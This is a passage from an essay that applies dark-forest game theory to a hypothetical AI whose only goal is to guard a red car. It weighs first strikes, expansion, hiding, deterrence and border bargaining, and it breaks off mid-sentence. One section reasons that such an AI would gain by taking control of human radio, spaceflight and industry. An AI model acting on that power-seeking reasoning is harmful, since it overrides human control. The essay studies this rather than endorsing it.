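A civilization that sees strange machines coming towards it may have no way to find out what they are for, and destroying them could look like the safest choice. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), every civilization reasons this way about every other, so they all keep quiet and attack any other they discover. If advanced civilizations behaved like this, the AI with the red car would have to fear peaceful aliens as well as aggressive ones, and it might decide to attack first.

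### Liu's axioms

Liu's characters start from two axioms: survival is a civilization's primary need, and civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. Two further ideas turn these axioms into a reason to destroy other civilizations. According to the "chain of suspicion", a civilization can't be sure that its neighbour means well, or that the neighbour believes *it* means well, and so on without end. The "technology explosion" is a sudden leap in technology that could make even a backward neighbour dangerous.

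Yu (2015), in *The Dark Forest Rule*, connects these ideas with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, the condition of people with no government to keep them from attacking one another. As Naudé summarizes Yu's version, civilizations can't be certain of each other's intentions because they belong to different species, distance limits communication, and finite resources could turn any of them into rivals. Yu's advice, to stay concealed because nobody knows what else is out there, is milder than Liu's.

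The technology explosion makes an attack seem urgent but also less likely to work. As Universe Today explains, a fleet's technology would not advance during the journey. Suppose the target is 100 light-years away and the fleet travels at half the speed of light. The attacker sees the target as it was a century ago, and the fleet takes two centuries to arrive, so the target has 300 years to develop beyond what the attacker saw. Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme for turning Mercury into solar collectors would take 31 years, so the target could have time for a project of that scale before the fleet arrived.

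*Dark Forest Theory* (Ou, 2026) shows with computer-checked proofs that the two axioms alone don't lead to violence. Two civilizations that put survival first and compete for finite matter could still live in peace if they could verify each other's intentions, if a greater power enforced treaties, if strikes nearly always failed, or if they interacted often enough to make cheating unprofitable.

The axioms also describe an AI with a local goal poorly. The AI wants to survive only so it can guard a car, and it doesn't want to grow. But if it expands for defence, it does grow, and neighbours who reason like Liu's characters couldn't tell that it was only protecting a car.

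### A game that rewards attacking

Naudé adapts two small games from an earlier analysis by Shehab Yasser. In the broadcasting game, Earth decides whether to send out a signal, and aliens who receive it can reply, ignore it or strike. In the detection game, the aliens already know about Earth and can strike or hold back. If they hold back, Earth can strike them. Here *g* is a positive number that stands for the value of removing a possible future threat:

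| Game | What happens | Payoff to Earth | Payoff to the aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting | Earth stays silent | 0 | 0 |
| Broadcasting | Earth broadcasts, and the aliens reply or ignore it | 0 | 0 |
| Broadcasting | Earth broadcasts, and the aliens strike | −1 | *g* |
| Detection | The aliens strike | −1 | *g* |
| Detection | The aliens hold back, and Earth strikes | *g* | −1 |
| Detection | Both hold back | 0 | 0 |

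One solves the games by starting with the last move. Aliens who hear a broadcast get *g* by striking and nothing otherwise, so they strike, and Earth does better by staying silent. In the detection game, Earth would strike if it got the chance, because *g* is positive. The aliens foresee this and strike first.

These results follow from the payoffs. A strike always succeeds, uses up nothing and earns *g* even if the target is harmless, while peaceful contact is worth nothing. The aliens would therefore prefer to strike even if Earth could prove that it would never attack, so suspicion plays no part in the outcome. If *g* were negative, because a strike took more effort than the danger justified or because the attacker disliked killing, neither side would attack and Earth could broadcast safely. Naudé's conclusion therefore depends on whether *g* is positive or negative, which nobody knows.

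The assumption that peaceful contact has a payoff of zero is also questionable. In the model from *Broadcasting in the Dark Forest*, two species that both survive a meeting divide their combined resources in proportion to their technology. As a result, some species gain by announcing themselves, unless they consider annihilation infinitely bad.

### The Hobbesian trap

In a Hobbesian trap, two parties who both prefer peace attack because each fears that the other will. In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue that people underestimate how hard it would be to translate an alien language. Without translation, neither side could reassure the other.

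Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis model contact with aliens on a game about the Cold War. According to Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, war is the risk-dominant outcome of this game, meaning that attacking is the better choice for a player who thinks the other side is equally likely to attack or hold back. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis carry this over to aliens by verbal argument, but say it "might be premature" to conclude that humanity should strike first.

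The philosopher Steven Firth replied in 2023 that communication with aliens is possible. Universe Today's *First contact could turn out well for humanity* (2023) reports his view that contact offers strong mutual benefits and is unlikely to threaten our existence. But Ou points out that a hostile civilization would send the same friendly message as a peaceful one, so even a translated message is no evidence of the sender's intentions.

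Ou's model shows what the trap depends on. Two civilizations have found each other, and a strike destroys its target with probability *q*. If the strike fails, the target strikes back with the same chance of success. Let *f* be the probability that the other side attacks. A civilization that waits then dies with probability *f* × *q*, and one that attacks dies with probability (1 − *q*) × *q*. Leaving aside the effort of launching the strike, attacking is safer only if

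*f* > 1 − *q*.

If a tenth of civilizations are hostile and would attack no matter what, this has the following consequences for the peaceful ones:

| Chance that a strike succeeds | How likely an attack must be before striking is safer | What peaceful civilizations do |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | They all strike |
| 60% | 40% | War and peace are both stable, but striking is risk-dominant |
| 20% | 80% | War and peace are both stable, but waiting is risk-dominant |

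The chain of suspicion does not necessarily end in war, but it can make an attack likely even if few civilizations are hostile. Suppose that 1% are hostile, and that peaceful ones attack with a probability equal to their own estimate of the danger. Each round of reasoning about the other side's fear then raises the estimate, to 63% after about 100 rounds and 99% after 500.

Ou objects that Liu's axioms don't imply that civilizations attack in proportion to their fear. If peaceful civilizations are all alike, none of them attacks until the danger *f* passes 1 − *q*, where *q* is the chance that a strike succeeds. When strikes succeed 60% of the time, the threshold is 40%, so at a danger of 1% no peaceful civilization attacks and the estimate stays at 1%. If 45% of civilizations were hostile, all the peaceful ones would attack too. The chain of suspicion can therefore worsen a situation that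 is already dangerous, but it can't create one from a slight suspicion.

The case for striking first therefore depends on how well strikes work. If Millidge is right that defenders have a strong advantage between galaxies, *q* is small and waiting is the safer choice. To justify striking first, an attacker with a 1% chance of success, as in the example with ten million garages, would need to be 99% sure that an attack was coming.

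Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, similarly thinks that fearing a civilization that exterminates others is sensible but doesn't make it rational to become one. He adds that advanced hunters wouldn't have to wait for broadcasts. They could examine every star with large telescopes or probes and destroy whatever they found, yet Earth has survived. As with berserkers, though, Earth's survival is weak evidence against distant hunters that attack only technological species.

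### Simulated civilizations

In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) simulated two civilizations on a square map. Each has a technology level that rises along an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and determines how far it can see and attack. A civilization above about 0.96 can reach the whole map. At every time step, one civilization, chosen at random, can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack destroys any weaker target within range, which then restarts its development.

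A civilization loses 1 when another destroys it. Attacking itself has a payoff between −0.2 and 0.1, which mostly represents moral scruples. The civilizations can't talk to each other, and each can observe the other's technology only imprecisely.

Kuusela and Roy also varied how deeply the civilizations reason. A level 1 civilization assumes the other acts at random. A level 2 civilization assumes the other is at level 1, so it considers what the other believes and wants.

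The results changed sharply where the payoff for attacking crossed zero. Above zero, about half of all actions were attacks, usually because one strong civilization kept hitting a weak one that couldn't reach it. Below zero, attacks were rare. At exactly zero, roughly a quarter of the actions were attacks, based on eight simulations for each reasoning level.

The next experiments concerned a strong civilization with a weaker neighbour that might overtake it. The table shows how the strong one behaved:

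| Payoff for attacking | What the strong civilization believes about its neighbour | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The neighbour has no scruples either | Always attacks | Always attacks |
| −0.1 | The neighbour has the same scruples | Attacks more often the surer it is that the neighbour will overtake it | Never attacks |
| −0.1 | There is a 50% chance that the neighbour has no scruples | (no simulation) | Attacks up to 23% of the time |

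In the last case, the strong civilization never attacked when it put the chance that its neighbour would overtake it below a half. Between a half and three-quarters, it attacked 3–6% of the time, and above three-quarters, 14–23%. The weak neighbour also hid more often, 31–50% of the time, compared with at most 8% when both sides were sure of each other's scruples.

Kuusela and Roy's results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that reasoning about the other side's reasoning reinforces the trap. When the two civilizations know each other's scruples, deeper reasoning removes the attacks, because the strong civilization realizes that its neighbour would gain nothing by attacking. Attacks return when the strong civilization is unsure of its neighbour's scruples, but there is no level-1 result to compare with in that case, and the margins of error are nearly 25 percentage points either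 way. A single figure of 23% could therefore be due to chance, though the attack rate rose in the same way for all four ranges of the neighbour's supposed beliefs.

The AI with the red car resembles the civilization with no scruples, which always attacks. That result depends on the assumptions that each civilization knows where the other is, that attacks arrive instantly, and that the stronger side always wins, all of which favour the attacker. Kuusela and Roy acknowledge these limits and say that assuming known locations is clearly unrealistic for our universe. Their set-up is closer to two rivals on one planet than to civilizations in different galaxies.

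### Neighbours nobody has seen

The models so far have only two players, but Jebari and Asker (2024) argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that finding one alien civilization nearby would be evidence of many more. For example, a circle with a radius of 100 light-years covers about 1/190,000 of the Milky Way's disc. If the AI found a civilization at that distance, and civilizations are spread evenly, there could be something like 190,000 of them. A single discovery is a weak basis for such an estimate, but it would make an otherwise empty galaxy very unlikely.

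Jebari and Asker infer that if so many civilizations exist and haven't destroyed one another, something probably stops them from attacking. Each side could then assume the other was unlikely to strike, so neither would have to strike out of fear.

The argument's weak point is its evidence that nobody attacks. Our strong radio signals have travelled only about 90 light-years, so most of those civilizations couldn't yet know about our technology, and we can infer little from their failure to attack. The survival of the newly discovered neighbour would be better evidence, especially if it had been conspicuous for thousands of years.

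Jebari and Asker also leave open what the restraining mechanism is, and it may not protect everyone. For instance, civilizations that hold back because others are watching might still attack if they thought nobody would see.

Having many civilizations doesn't by itself guarantee restraint, either. Dam summarizes a 2026 game by Noemi Navarro and Jean-Christophe Pereau, in which many civilizations want a newly discovered planet destroyed, but each would prefer that another did it. As the number of civilizations grows, the chance that at least one attacks falls, but only towards 1 − *c*/*v*, where *c* is the cost of attacking and *v* is the value of having the planet destroyed. If *c* is a tenth of *v*, each of ten civilizations has about a 23% chance of attacking, and the chance that at least one attacks is 92%. With a million civilizations, that chance is still 90%.

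The two arguments differ on what unseen civilizations want, and observation can't settle the question. Kwan Hong Tan's simulations, also from 2026, include civilizations that enter and leave the galaxy, and observers who become more hostile after an attack. Dam reports that Tan thinks the dark forest arises only in some circumstances.

### What an incomplete list does to the argument

Dam asks how much any case for striking first is worth when nobody can be sure they have found all the other players. Dam examined sixteen analyses of striking first, including several about human wars, and ten of them assume that all the players are known.

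In Dam's model, an AI that has found a neighbour can strike it, cooperate with it or do neither. Any unseen civilizations close enough to respond might punish a strike, punish cooperation, help the AI or destroy the neighbour themselves. Dam measures each choice by the AI's expected lifetime, counted as the number of time steps it starts alive.

Suppose the AI knows that its neighbour will attack in every step after the first, with a 99% chance of success each time. The AI's own strikes work 90% of the time. It also has a 10% chance of dying in each step for unrelated reasons. Over three steps, it is certain to begin the first and has a 90% chance of beginning the second, whether or not it strikes. If it does nothing, its chance of beginning the third is less than 1%, so it begins 1.91 steps on average. If it strikes in the first step, it will usually destroy the neighbour before any attack,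 and its chance of beginning the third step is 73%. It then begins 2.63 steps on average, 0.72 more than if it does nothing.

Unseen civilizations could reverse this. In the worst case for striking, they almost certainly kill the AI if it strikes. If it holds back, they destroy the neighbour and protect the AI. Holding back is then better by nearly 0.9 steps. If *w* is the probability that unseen civilizations act at all, striking is sure to be the better choice only if

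(1 − *w*) × 0.72 ≥ *w* × 0.9,

which means that *w* can be at most 0.445. In general, if a choice is better by *m* steps when no unseen civilization acts, the highest safe value of *w* is

*m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1)),

where *a* is the AI's chance of getting through a step in which nobody attacks it, and *n* is the number of steps after the first. Dam proves that when unseen civilizations could respond by the next step, this limit is below one half for all three choices, however much the AI knows about its neighbour. Above the limit, there is always some belief about the unseen civilizations that makes another choice better. The only exception is an AI that knows every other choice would destroy it.

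For a strike against the known aggressor, the limit depends on how far ahead the AI looks:

| Steps after the first | Highest safe chance that unseen civilizations act | The same, if they never help the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The middle column falls so far because each step carries a 10% risk. Even if the strike removes the neighbour for good, the AI probably won't live much longer than ten steps, so the benefit of the strike stops growing. A powerful helper could keep it alive for all two hundred steps. Without helpers, the limit stays just under one half. An AI that doubts anyone would help a stranger can therefore ignore the most dramatic of these numbers.

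The result covers every possible belief, including the belief that unseen civilizations would punish a strike and reward restraint. An AI with more definite beliefs, such as that unseen civilizations would attack it whatever it did, might reasonably strike even if *w* were well above 0.445. Peaceful choices also have a limit, which is 0.459 over sixty later steps for cooperating with a partner that always cooperates in return. Dam says that the results don't recommend any course of action and show only that a case based on the neighbour alone depends on how likely others are to act.

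Unseen civilizations can even make a strike safer, as another of Dam's examples shows. A strong attacker is about to hit the AI, with a 99% chance of success. If the AI strikes a harmless neighbour, it reveals itself to a weak attacker, which attacks before the strong one, with a 10% chance of success. The strong attacker has only one shot and thinks the AI may be gone before it arrives, so it chooses another victim. The AI can expect to survive for 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes, and 1.97 if it does nothing. The example is contrived, but it shows that attracting attention doesn't always increase the danger.

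Distance makes a case for striking more reliable, because a response takes time to arrive. Over six later steps, the limit rises from 0.398 to 0.525 if no unseen civilization could respond before the third step, and to 0.768 if none could respond before the fifth. Dam argues that an AI could never be certain that a response would take that long, though it could become more confident by searching its surroundings.

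The earlier rough estimate put the chance that any civilizations exist within reach at 22%. If the AI treated this as the chance that an unseen one would act, then under these limits a strike against a known aggressor would be safe over two or six later steps but not over two hundred. However, that estimate applies before the AI has found anyone. If Jebari and Asker are right, finding an aggressor nearby should greatly raise the AI's estimate of the chance that others are nearby too.

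### A strike needs a target

All these arguments begin when one civilization has found another. An AI that fears aliens it has never detected has nobody to strike, and none of these models covers whether to claim an empty galaxy.

By the time the AI detected a fast-expanding civilization, a first strike would probably be useless. Suppose the civilization started a billion light-years away and spreads at 90% of the speed of light. When light from the start of its expansion reaches the AI, its frontier is only 100 million light-years away (ignoring the expansion of space). A weapon launched at once, at nearly the speed of light, would meet the frontier after about 50 million years and reach the aliens' home after a billion. By then they would have been expanding for two billion years and could hold millions of galaxies.

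A first strike makes more sense against a young civilization that still depends on one planet or star. The target would also have to be fairly close, because a distant one would have time to spread before the weapon arrived. Given that we see no alien settlers, Sandberg and colleagues' estimate implies that such a neighbour is very unlikely to exist in our own galaxy.

Dark forest reasoning still affects the case for defensive expansion because it could increase *p*, the probability that hostile aliens come. Even peaceful civilizations might attack out of fear. This makes little difference to the earlier calculations, which already treated every civilization within reach as hostile, but it makes that assumption look less extreme.

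Claiming territory also makes an AI easier to find, and its borders will eventually bring it into contact with several neighbours, any of which might decide to strike first. The AI would be harder to destroy if it were spread over many galaxies, so by Ou's argument its neighbours would have less reason to try. But this protection depends on them not knowing that the AI cares only about one car.

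## Hiding compared with expanding

An AI that fears being found could keep quiet and leave the stars alone. Whether this would protect the red car better than holding territory depends on which kinds of civilization are out there. A hunter of the kind Liu describes has to find its victims, so hiding works against it. A grabby civilization that uses every star it reaches would take the car's star apart even if it never noticed the car.

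### What hiding requires

The waste heat that astronomers look for is hard to avoid. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, points out that a Dyson sphere can reduce its waste heat only by sending some of its energy away in another form, such as a radio beam. According to *Technosignatures in the Thermal Infrared* (2019), the heat lasts as long as the technology does.

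An AI with a local goal can avoid most of the problem by using very little energy. Earth gives off about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of heat. An AI running on a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, would add less than a hundred-millionth to that.

An AI that wanted all of the Sun's output could only make the heat less conspicuous. A surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a cooler sphere has to be much larger. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at Earth's distance from the Sun would need roughly an Earth's mass of material. Scaling that up gives:

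| Temperature of the shell | Distance from the Sun (Earth's distance = 1) | Mass of a one-centimetre shell |
|---|---|---|
| 394 K (121 °C) | 1 | 1 Earth |
| 100 K | 16 | 240 Earths |
| 30 K | 170 | 30,000 Earths |
| 10 K | 1,550 | 2.4 million Earths, or 7 Suns |

All the planets together have a mass of about 450 Earths, so the spheres in the last two rows would need far thinner material. Wright finds that the best use of a given mass is generally a small, hot sphere. A civilization would build a large, cold one only if it had some other reason to, such as hiding.

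Extreme cold might not be enough to hide a civilization either. Curtis and colleagues describe an earlier search by the astronomer Brian Lacki for galaxies enclosed behind screens barely warmer than the background radiation, the faint glow left over from the Big Bang. He found none among about three million galaxies. Curtis and colleagues also point out that dust glowing in the infrared should redden the light from a galaxy's gas, but a source of waste heat need not, so it would be difficult to disguise machinery as dust.

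The AI could also send the energy somewhere harmless. With the Sun's surface at about 5,800 K and waste heat leaving at 300 K, thermodynamics allows a sphere around the Sun to turn up to 95% of the energy into work, which could leave as a narrow beam. Anyone in the beam's path could detect it very easily, and the other 5% would still leave as heat. The AI could possibly dump energy into a very large black hole instead, since these are colder than the background radiation, but the nearest is at the centre of the galaxy, about 26,000 light-years away.

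### What Earth has already given away

An AI from Earth couldn't erase the evidence of our civilization that has already travelled into space. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) note in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* that our radio signals may already have alerted nearby aliens, and that greenhouse gases are changing the spectrum of Earth's atmosphere, which a distant astronomer could measure. Aliens who noticed could prepare a response for years before we could know about it, because light from them would take that long to reach us.

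Our radio signals have so far travelled at most about 100 light-years, reaching only about 17,000 stars, or one in six million of the galaxy's stars. If Earth fell silent today, a listener 5,000 light-years away could detect our signals for only about a century, starting about 5,000 years from now. Aliens who have studied Earth's oxygen could have known for a very long time that it has life, but few could know yet that it has industry.

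If the AI dismantled a swarm like Armstrong and Sandberg's after launching its probes, each distant observer would also have only a few decades to see it.

### What expansion gives away

Expansion could provoke an attack, as Baum and colleagues warned, and the attackers needn't be selfish. They might value civilizations in general and decide that a fast-growing one would destroy others, as humans have destroyed many species on Earth. Their best time to strike would be early, because a civilization becomes harder to destroy as it spreads. Baum and colleagues don't estimate how likely this is, and say that doing so would be difficult.

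The early danger depends on how close the observer is. Suppose the AI's probes travel at half the speed of light, in jumps of 10 light-years, and take a century to copy themselves. An observer who sees the first launch immediately fires a weapon that travels at 99% of the speed of light:

| Distance of the observer | The weapon arrives after | Star systems the AI has reached by then |
|---|---|---|
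| In the Solar System | almost no time | only its own |
| 10 light-years | 20 years | a few, with probes only just landing |
| 100 light-years | 200 years | about 130 |
| 1,000 light-years | 2,000 years | about 80,000 |

A civilization 1,000 light-years away could no longer destroy the AI with one shot and would have little reason to try. But the car, the only thing the AI cares about, is no harder to destroy than before. If the civilization fires anyway, the AI may survive in 80,000 places but lose the car.

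In *Self-Preservation and Information*, Lane argues that a colonial empire of 100 planets would be 100 times more observable than a single planet, and that finding one colony would probably reveal the others. The ratio holds only while each colony is very hard to see. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being noticed, there is about a 10% chance that someone notices at least one of 100 colonies, and it is practically certain that someone notices at least one of 10,000. Lane also doubts that colonies would work as a buffer, because a stealthy invader could slip between them.

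### Spreading without being seen

Expansion can be inconspicuous. A quiet expansionist would spread as widely as a grabby civilization but leave the stars as they are. It would let life and even civilizations develop inside its territory, and step in only when one of them threatened to become a rival.

An AI could place a one-gigawatt outpost at each of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars, and the outposts together would give off less than a millionth of the Sun's output. The untouched stars would serve as a reserve. Sensors 3,100 light-years from home would give about 31 years' warning of an invader travelling at 99% of the speed of light, long enough to build a swarm like Armstrong and Sandberg's. An AI that wants territory only for protection would get many of the benefits of defensive expansion this way, with much less exposure.

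Brin's point about variety counts against quiet expansion as an explanation of the empty sky, since one defector could build something visible. This matters less to a single AI choosing a policy, which only has to keep its own outposts quiet. A large quiet majority might also be able to contain a few defectors.

If quiet expansion is a good policy, however, somebody may have adopted it already. Self-indication, the assumption behind Finnveden's estimate, favours quiet expansionists over grabby aliens because they leave room for more observers like us. But they also let civilizations arise late, so they don't explain why humans seem to be early, unless they impose a deadline at some point. If they already rule the galaxy, an AI that launches self-replicating probes is doing what they would want to stop.

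### Civilizations that watch

Lane reaches a similar conclusion from two goals that any advanced civilization should share, surviving and acquiring resources. Lane thinks materials from other stars would be too expensive to transport, which leaves information as the resource worth collecting. A civilization would therefore hide its home to survive, and spy on other planets for the sake of both goals.

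In Lane's example, a civilization near the galactic centre launches 50 self-replicating probes, each of which builds ten more. The probes station themselves about 200 light-years apart and cover the galaxy's disc in around five million years. (Lane allows three rounds of copying, but a single layer of stations would need about 250,000 probes, which would take a fourth round.) The stations send more probes to promising planets to study their life and culture for as long as this seems safe, and to destroy the inhabitants if they advance too far.

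According to Lane, rapid progress in AI would make humanity look dangerous. An AI that stayed on Earth and used little energy could therefore still set off the attack because of its intelligence, particularly if the probes were listening to human communications. Hiding from distant telescopes would not protect it from the probes.

Evidence for the hypothesis is thin. Lane predicts that we will receive no deliberate signals and see no widespread colonies, but we would expect the same if the galaxy were empty. Lane also thinks watchers are probably active on or near Earth, but accepts that there is no decisive evidence of them. The conclusion depends on other civilizations having arisen in our galaxy. Lane considers this very likely, whereas Sandberg and colleagues put the odds at roughly even before considering the absence of settlers.

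### Sleeping until the universe cools

Some civilizations might be quiet because they are waiting for the universe to cool, as Sandberg suggested. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković call this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer, and base it on the energy that computers need. Erasing one bit of information uses at least

*E* = *k* × *T* × ln 2

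of energy, where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Space is now at about 2.7 K. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach its lowest temperature, around 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K, and each joule will then pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures.

The machines that guard a sleeping civilization's territory could be few in number, and they might enforce a ban on self-replicating probes. A system can have some chance of lasting forever even if it adds backup copies at a slow, logarithmic rate. A newcomer inside the territory would face reinforcements that grow with the square of the elapsed time, as the call for help reaches more outposts.

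In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue that waiting would bring no such benefit at first. The formula assumes that the heat has to go into the background radiation, but a civilization could put it somewhere else. Heat flowing from a hot object to a colder one can power an engine that erases bits, whatever the temperature of the sky. Waiting helps only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every such temperature difference. Until then, the cooling of the universe is an additional reason to seize matter, even cold and inert matter.

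This reply seems right about the physics of computation, so an AI shouldn't count on its neighbours being dormant. The AI with the car could still lie dormant, but its only reason would be to avoid attention.

An AI that slept for a million years without awake and capable guards could wake to find that a harmless species had become a rival. Reiss and Feng describe the same danger for crews of very fast ships, because a million years pass outside for every century on board the fastest ships they consider. They think this danger, together with the vulnerability of such ships, gives civilizations a strong motive for dark forest behaviour.

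Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković also mention civilizations that never leave home. They calculate that, at the lowest temperature, the mass of the Earth could power more computation than the whole observable universe could today, so staying put might satisfy many goals. But they call this strategy risky because expansive civilizations may exist. This is the defensive argument for expansion, and whether it succeeds depends on how that risk compares with the risk of being seen.

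### When each policy wins

Let *h* be the chance that a hostile and stronger civilization is already close enough to strike early. Let *d*₁ be the chance that it notices the AI if the AI expands, *d*₂ the chance if the AI hides, and *q* the chance that its strike destroys the car. With *p* and *r* as before, and leaving effort aside, expanding is safer than hiding if

*p* × *r* > *h* × (*d*₁ − *d*₂) × *q*.

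The left side is the protection that territory gives against aliens who come later. The right side is the extra risk of attracting an attack now. The next table starts from the earlier examples, in which *p* is 22% and *r* is one in a hundred. For *h*, it begins with the 0.4% chance that Sandberg and colleagues give for another civilization in our galaxy, and assumes the worst about its intentions and location. The other numbers are invented:

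| Situation | Benefit of territory | Added risk of attack | Safer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 0.4%, expansion adds 50 points to the chance of being noticed, *q* = 90% | 0.22% | 0.18% | Expanding, narrowly |
| The same, but hidden watchers are plausible (*h* = 5%) | 0.22% | 2.25% | Hiding |
| Watchers are plausible but would notice the AI anyway (expansion adds 2 points) | 0.22% | 0.09% | Expanding |
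| Watchers are plausible but defence is very strong (*q* = 1%, *r* = 1 in 10,000) | 0.002% | 0.025% | Hiding |

In the first situation, the AI should switch to hiding if *h* is above about 0.5%. The 0.4% figure assumes that we would have noticed settlers, but seeing no settlers doesn't rule out quiet watchers. Someone who gives quiet watchers even a 1% chance should prefer hiding, unless the watchers would notice the AI anyway.

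A strong defence makes an early strike on an expanding AI less likely to succeed, but it also makes the garage safer without any territory, so the AI gains less by expanding. If attackers usually win, *q* is high and early exposure is very dangerous. The AI would then need a very large territory to be safe from later arrivals, and it would have to survive the early period to get one.

If contact is distant, hiding is better than expanding, at least for a while. On the earlier estimate for neighbours 2 billion light-years away, a delay of a million years loses 0.075% of the AI's eventual territory. If protection is proportional to territory, the loss is less than two-millionths of *V*, about a thousandth of the added risk in the first situation. The AI could spend the million years searching with telescopes, which give off no traceable signal, and expand if it found nobody. The search would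 be worthwhile if it reduced the added risk by more than about a thousandth. However, telescopes would probably miss a small, silent probe in the outer Solar System, and the probe would still be there when the AI launched.

If an expanding civilization's frontier were already close, hiding would fail because the frontier would reach the AI's star whether or not the AI was hidden. Expanding would help only if the AI had time to build something that could stop the frontier.

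### Why an AI that fears the dark forest might take less

If hunters destroy every civilization that becomes conspicuous, few grabby civilizations will survive to threaten the car, so a belief in the dark forest raises *h* and lowers *p*. Both could still be dangerous if hunters live in our galaxy and grabby civilizations are spreading from distant ones. But the grabby civilizations would then have to get past the hunters, who would unintentionally protect the car.

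Fear of hunters also limits how much of its resources an AI can use. If it kept its waste heat below a thousandth of what Earth gives off, it could use about six times as much energy as humanity does now, but only one three-trillionth of the Sun's output. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would be giving up nearly all it could make, and might prefer to risk detection. The AI with the car would give up almost nothing it values. Dark forest reasoning therefore restrains a defender much more than it restrains an AI that wants the stars for their own sake.

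An AI that hides might still be a danger to people on Earth. Humans broadcast, burn fuel and launch spacecraft, and any of these might give away the car's position. If hunters are the main danger, the AI has a reason to control human radio and spaceflight, and perhaps industry. In the first situation in the table, it could gain at most 0.36% of *V* from this, even if silence removed the whole danger. That is a little more than the 0.22% it could gain from territory, and it could lose the car if it tried to take control and failed.

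If the AI's goal allows it to move the car, a less drastic option is to hide the car in a garage in interstellar space. A garage that runs on a kilowatt could give off its heat at 10 K through a surface of about two square kilometres. It would be extremely hard to find, and even a grabby civilization that took every star might never find it. The AI could then leave humanity alone, even though human activity is easier to detect.

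## Deterrence, bargaining and trade at first contact

An AI could protect the red car without hiding or expanding, either by deterring an attack or by agreeing with the aliens that nobody touches the car. It could leave most of the work for either approach until the aliens were close. If threats or agreements protected the car as well as holding territory would, the AI would have much less reason to claim other galaxies early.

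### Why a disarming strike is a poor bet

In *MAD with Aliens?*, Janne Korhonen uses the history of the Cold War to ask whether a civilization could safely destroy another before it became a threat. Some American planners reasoned that nuclear war was inevitable and would be worse the longer it was delayed, so the United States should start one soon. In 1954 an advisory group briefed President Eisenhower on such a plan. Besides raising moral objections, the plan would almost certainly have let a few Soviet warheads through.

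An attacker in another star system would have the same problem. Its information would be at least 400 years old when its weapon arrived, even if a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, and almost 900 years old if there were only 100,000. By then the target might have colonies around other stars, or hidden habitats in the outer parts of its own system.

A few survivors would be enough to make the attack fail. Five thousand people growing by 1% a year would become seven billion in about 1,400 years. Korhonen gives about 700 years, which would need 2% growth. Unseen witnesses are also a danger. Korhonen thinks they would probably be offshoots of the victim's or the attacker's species, since advanced species are likely to be rare. The attacker also can't learn by practice, because it would have to fight and survive several such wars before it could judge aliens' strength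 reliably.

Korhonen puts these risks into one formula. The attacker escapes punishment only if it finds every important target, hits them all hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and has no third civilization to fear:

*P*(punished) = 1 − *P*(finds) × *P*(hits) × *P*(destroys) × *P*(no third party).

Suppose an attacker escapes punishment only if four independent conditions all hold. If it is 95% sure of each, it still has an 18.5% chance of being punished. At 90%, the chance is 34%. Punishment could be severe, since a one-tonne probe at half the speed of light carries about half the energy of the world's nuclear weapons.

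Korhonen's argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that a civilization with nothing to fear has no reason to attack. That may be true of the paranoid neighbours he has in mind, but a grabby civilization that wants the matter in the car's star system would attack even if it feared no one. The second is that technology eventually reaches limits, so even a very old civilization can't make itself invulnerable. He accepts that either assumption could be wrong.

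The formula also leaves out the danger of waiting. A civilization certain that its neighbour would strike would accept an 18.5% risk of retaliation, so Ou's comparison of the two risks is the better guide to whether anyone would attack. And the formula assumes that every failed strike leads to retaliation, although survivors might prefer to stay hidden.

### What the AI could threaten

The AI could hide a few launchers around the edge of the Solar System and announce that they would fire if anyone destroyed the car. This would require very little territory. But once the car was gone, an AI that cared only about the car would gain nothing by retaliating, and aliens who understood its goal would know that. To make the threat credible, the AI would have to build launchers that fired automatically and accept the risk that they fired by mistake.

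To retaliate, the defender would also have to know who attacked. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, list the difficulty of telling which of several adversaries attacked among the problems that imperfect observation creates for deterrence. A projectile that has changed course on the way gives little clue to its origin.

Whether deterrence works depends mostly on the attacker's size. Korhonen estimates from the literature on nuclear deterrence that a threat to destroy between 1% and 10% of what a civilization has would deter it. A few fast projectiles could do that much damage to a species living on one planet. To deter a grabby civilization with 10 million galaxies, an AI would have to threaten at least 100,000 of them, which it couldn't do if it were confined to one solar system. By this estimate, deterrence is useful against young, frightened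 neighbours but nearly useless against the large ones that defensive expansion is supposed to stop.

But expecting to lose more than they would gain by taking the car's surroundings is enough to deter the large ones, even if they don't fear ruin, and this makes bargaining relevant.

### A border that both sides prefer to war

The political scientist James Fearon noticed that war is a puzzle even when both sides have good reasons to fight. Fighting destroys things, so both sides would be better off agreeing to the likely outcome without a war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines what stops them from doing so.

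Suppose that the AI has expanded after all, and that it and an alien civilization both want 1,000 galaxies lying between them. The AI would win a war for them with probability 40%, and each side would use up resources worth 100 galaxies in fighting. By going to war, the AI can expect 400 − 100 = 300 galaxies, and the aliens 600 − 100 = 500. Any border that gives the AI between 300 and 500 galaxies is therefore better for both than fighting. In general, if the AI wins with probability *w*, and war costs the AI a share *a* of the disputed territory and the aliens a share *b*, both sides prefer any peaceful share between

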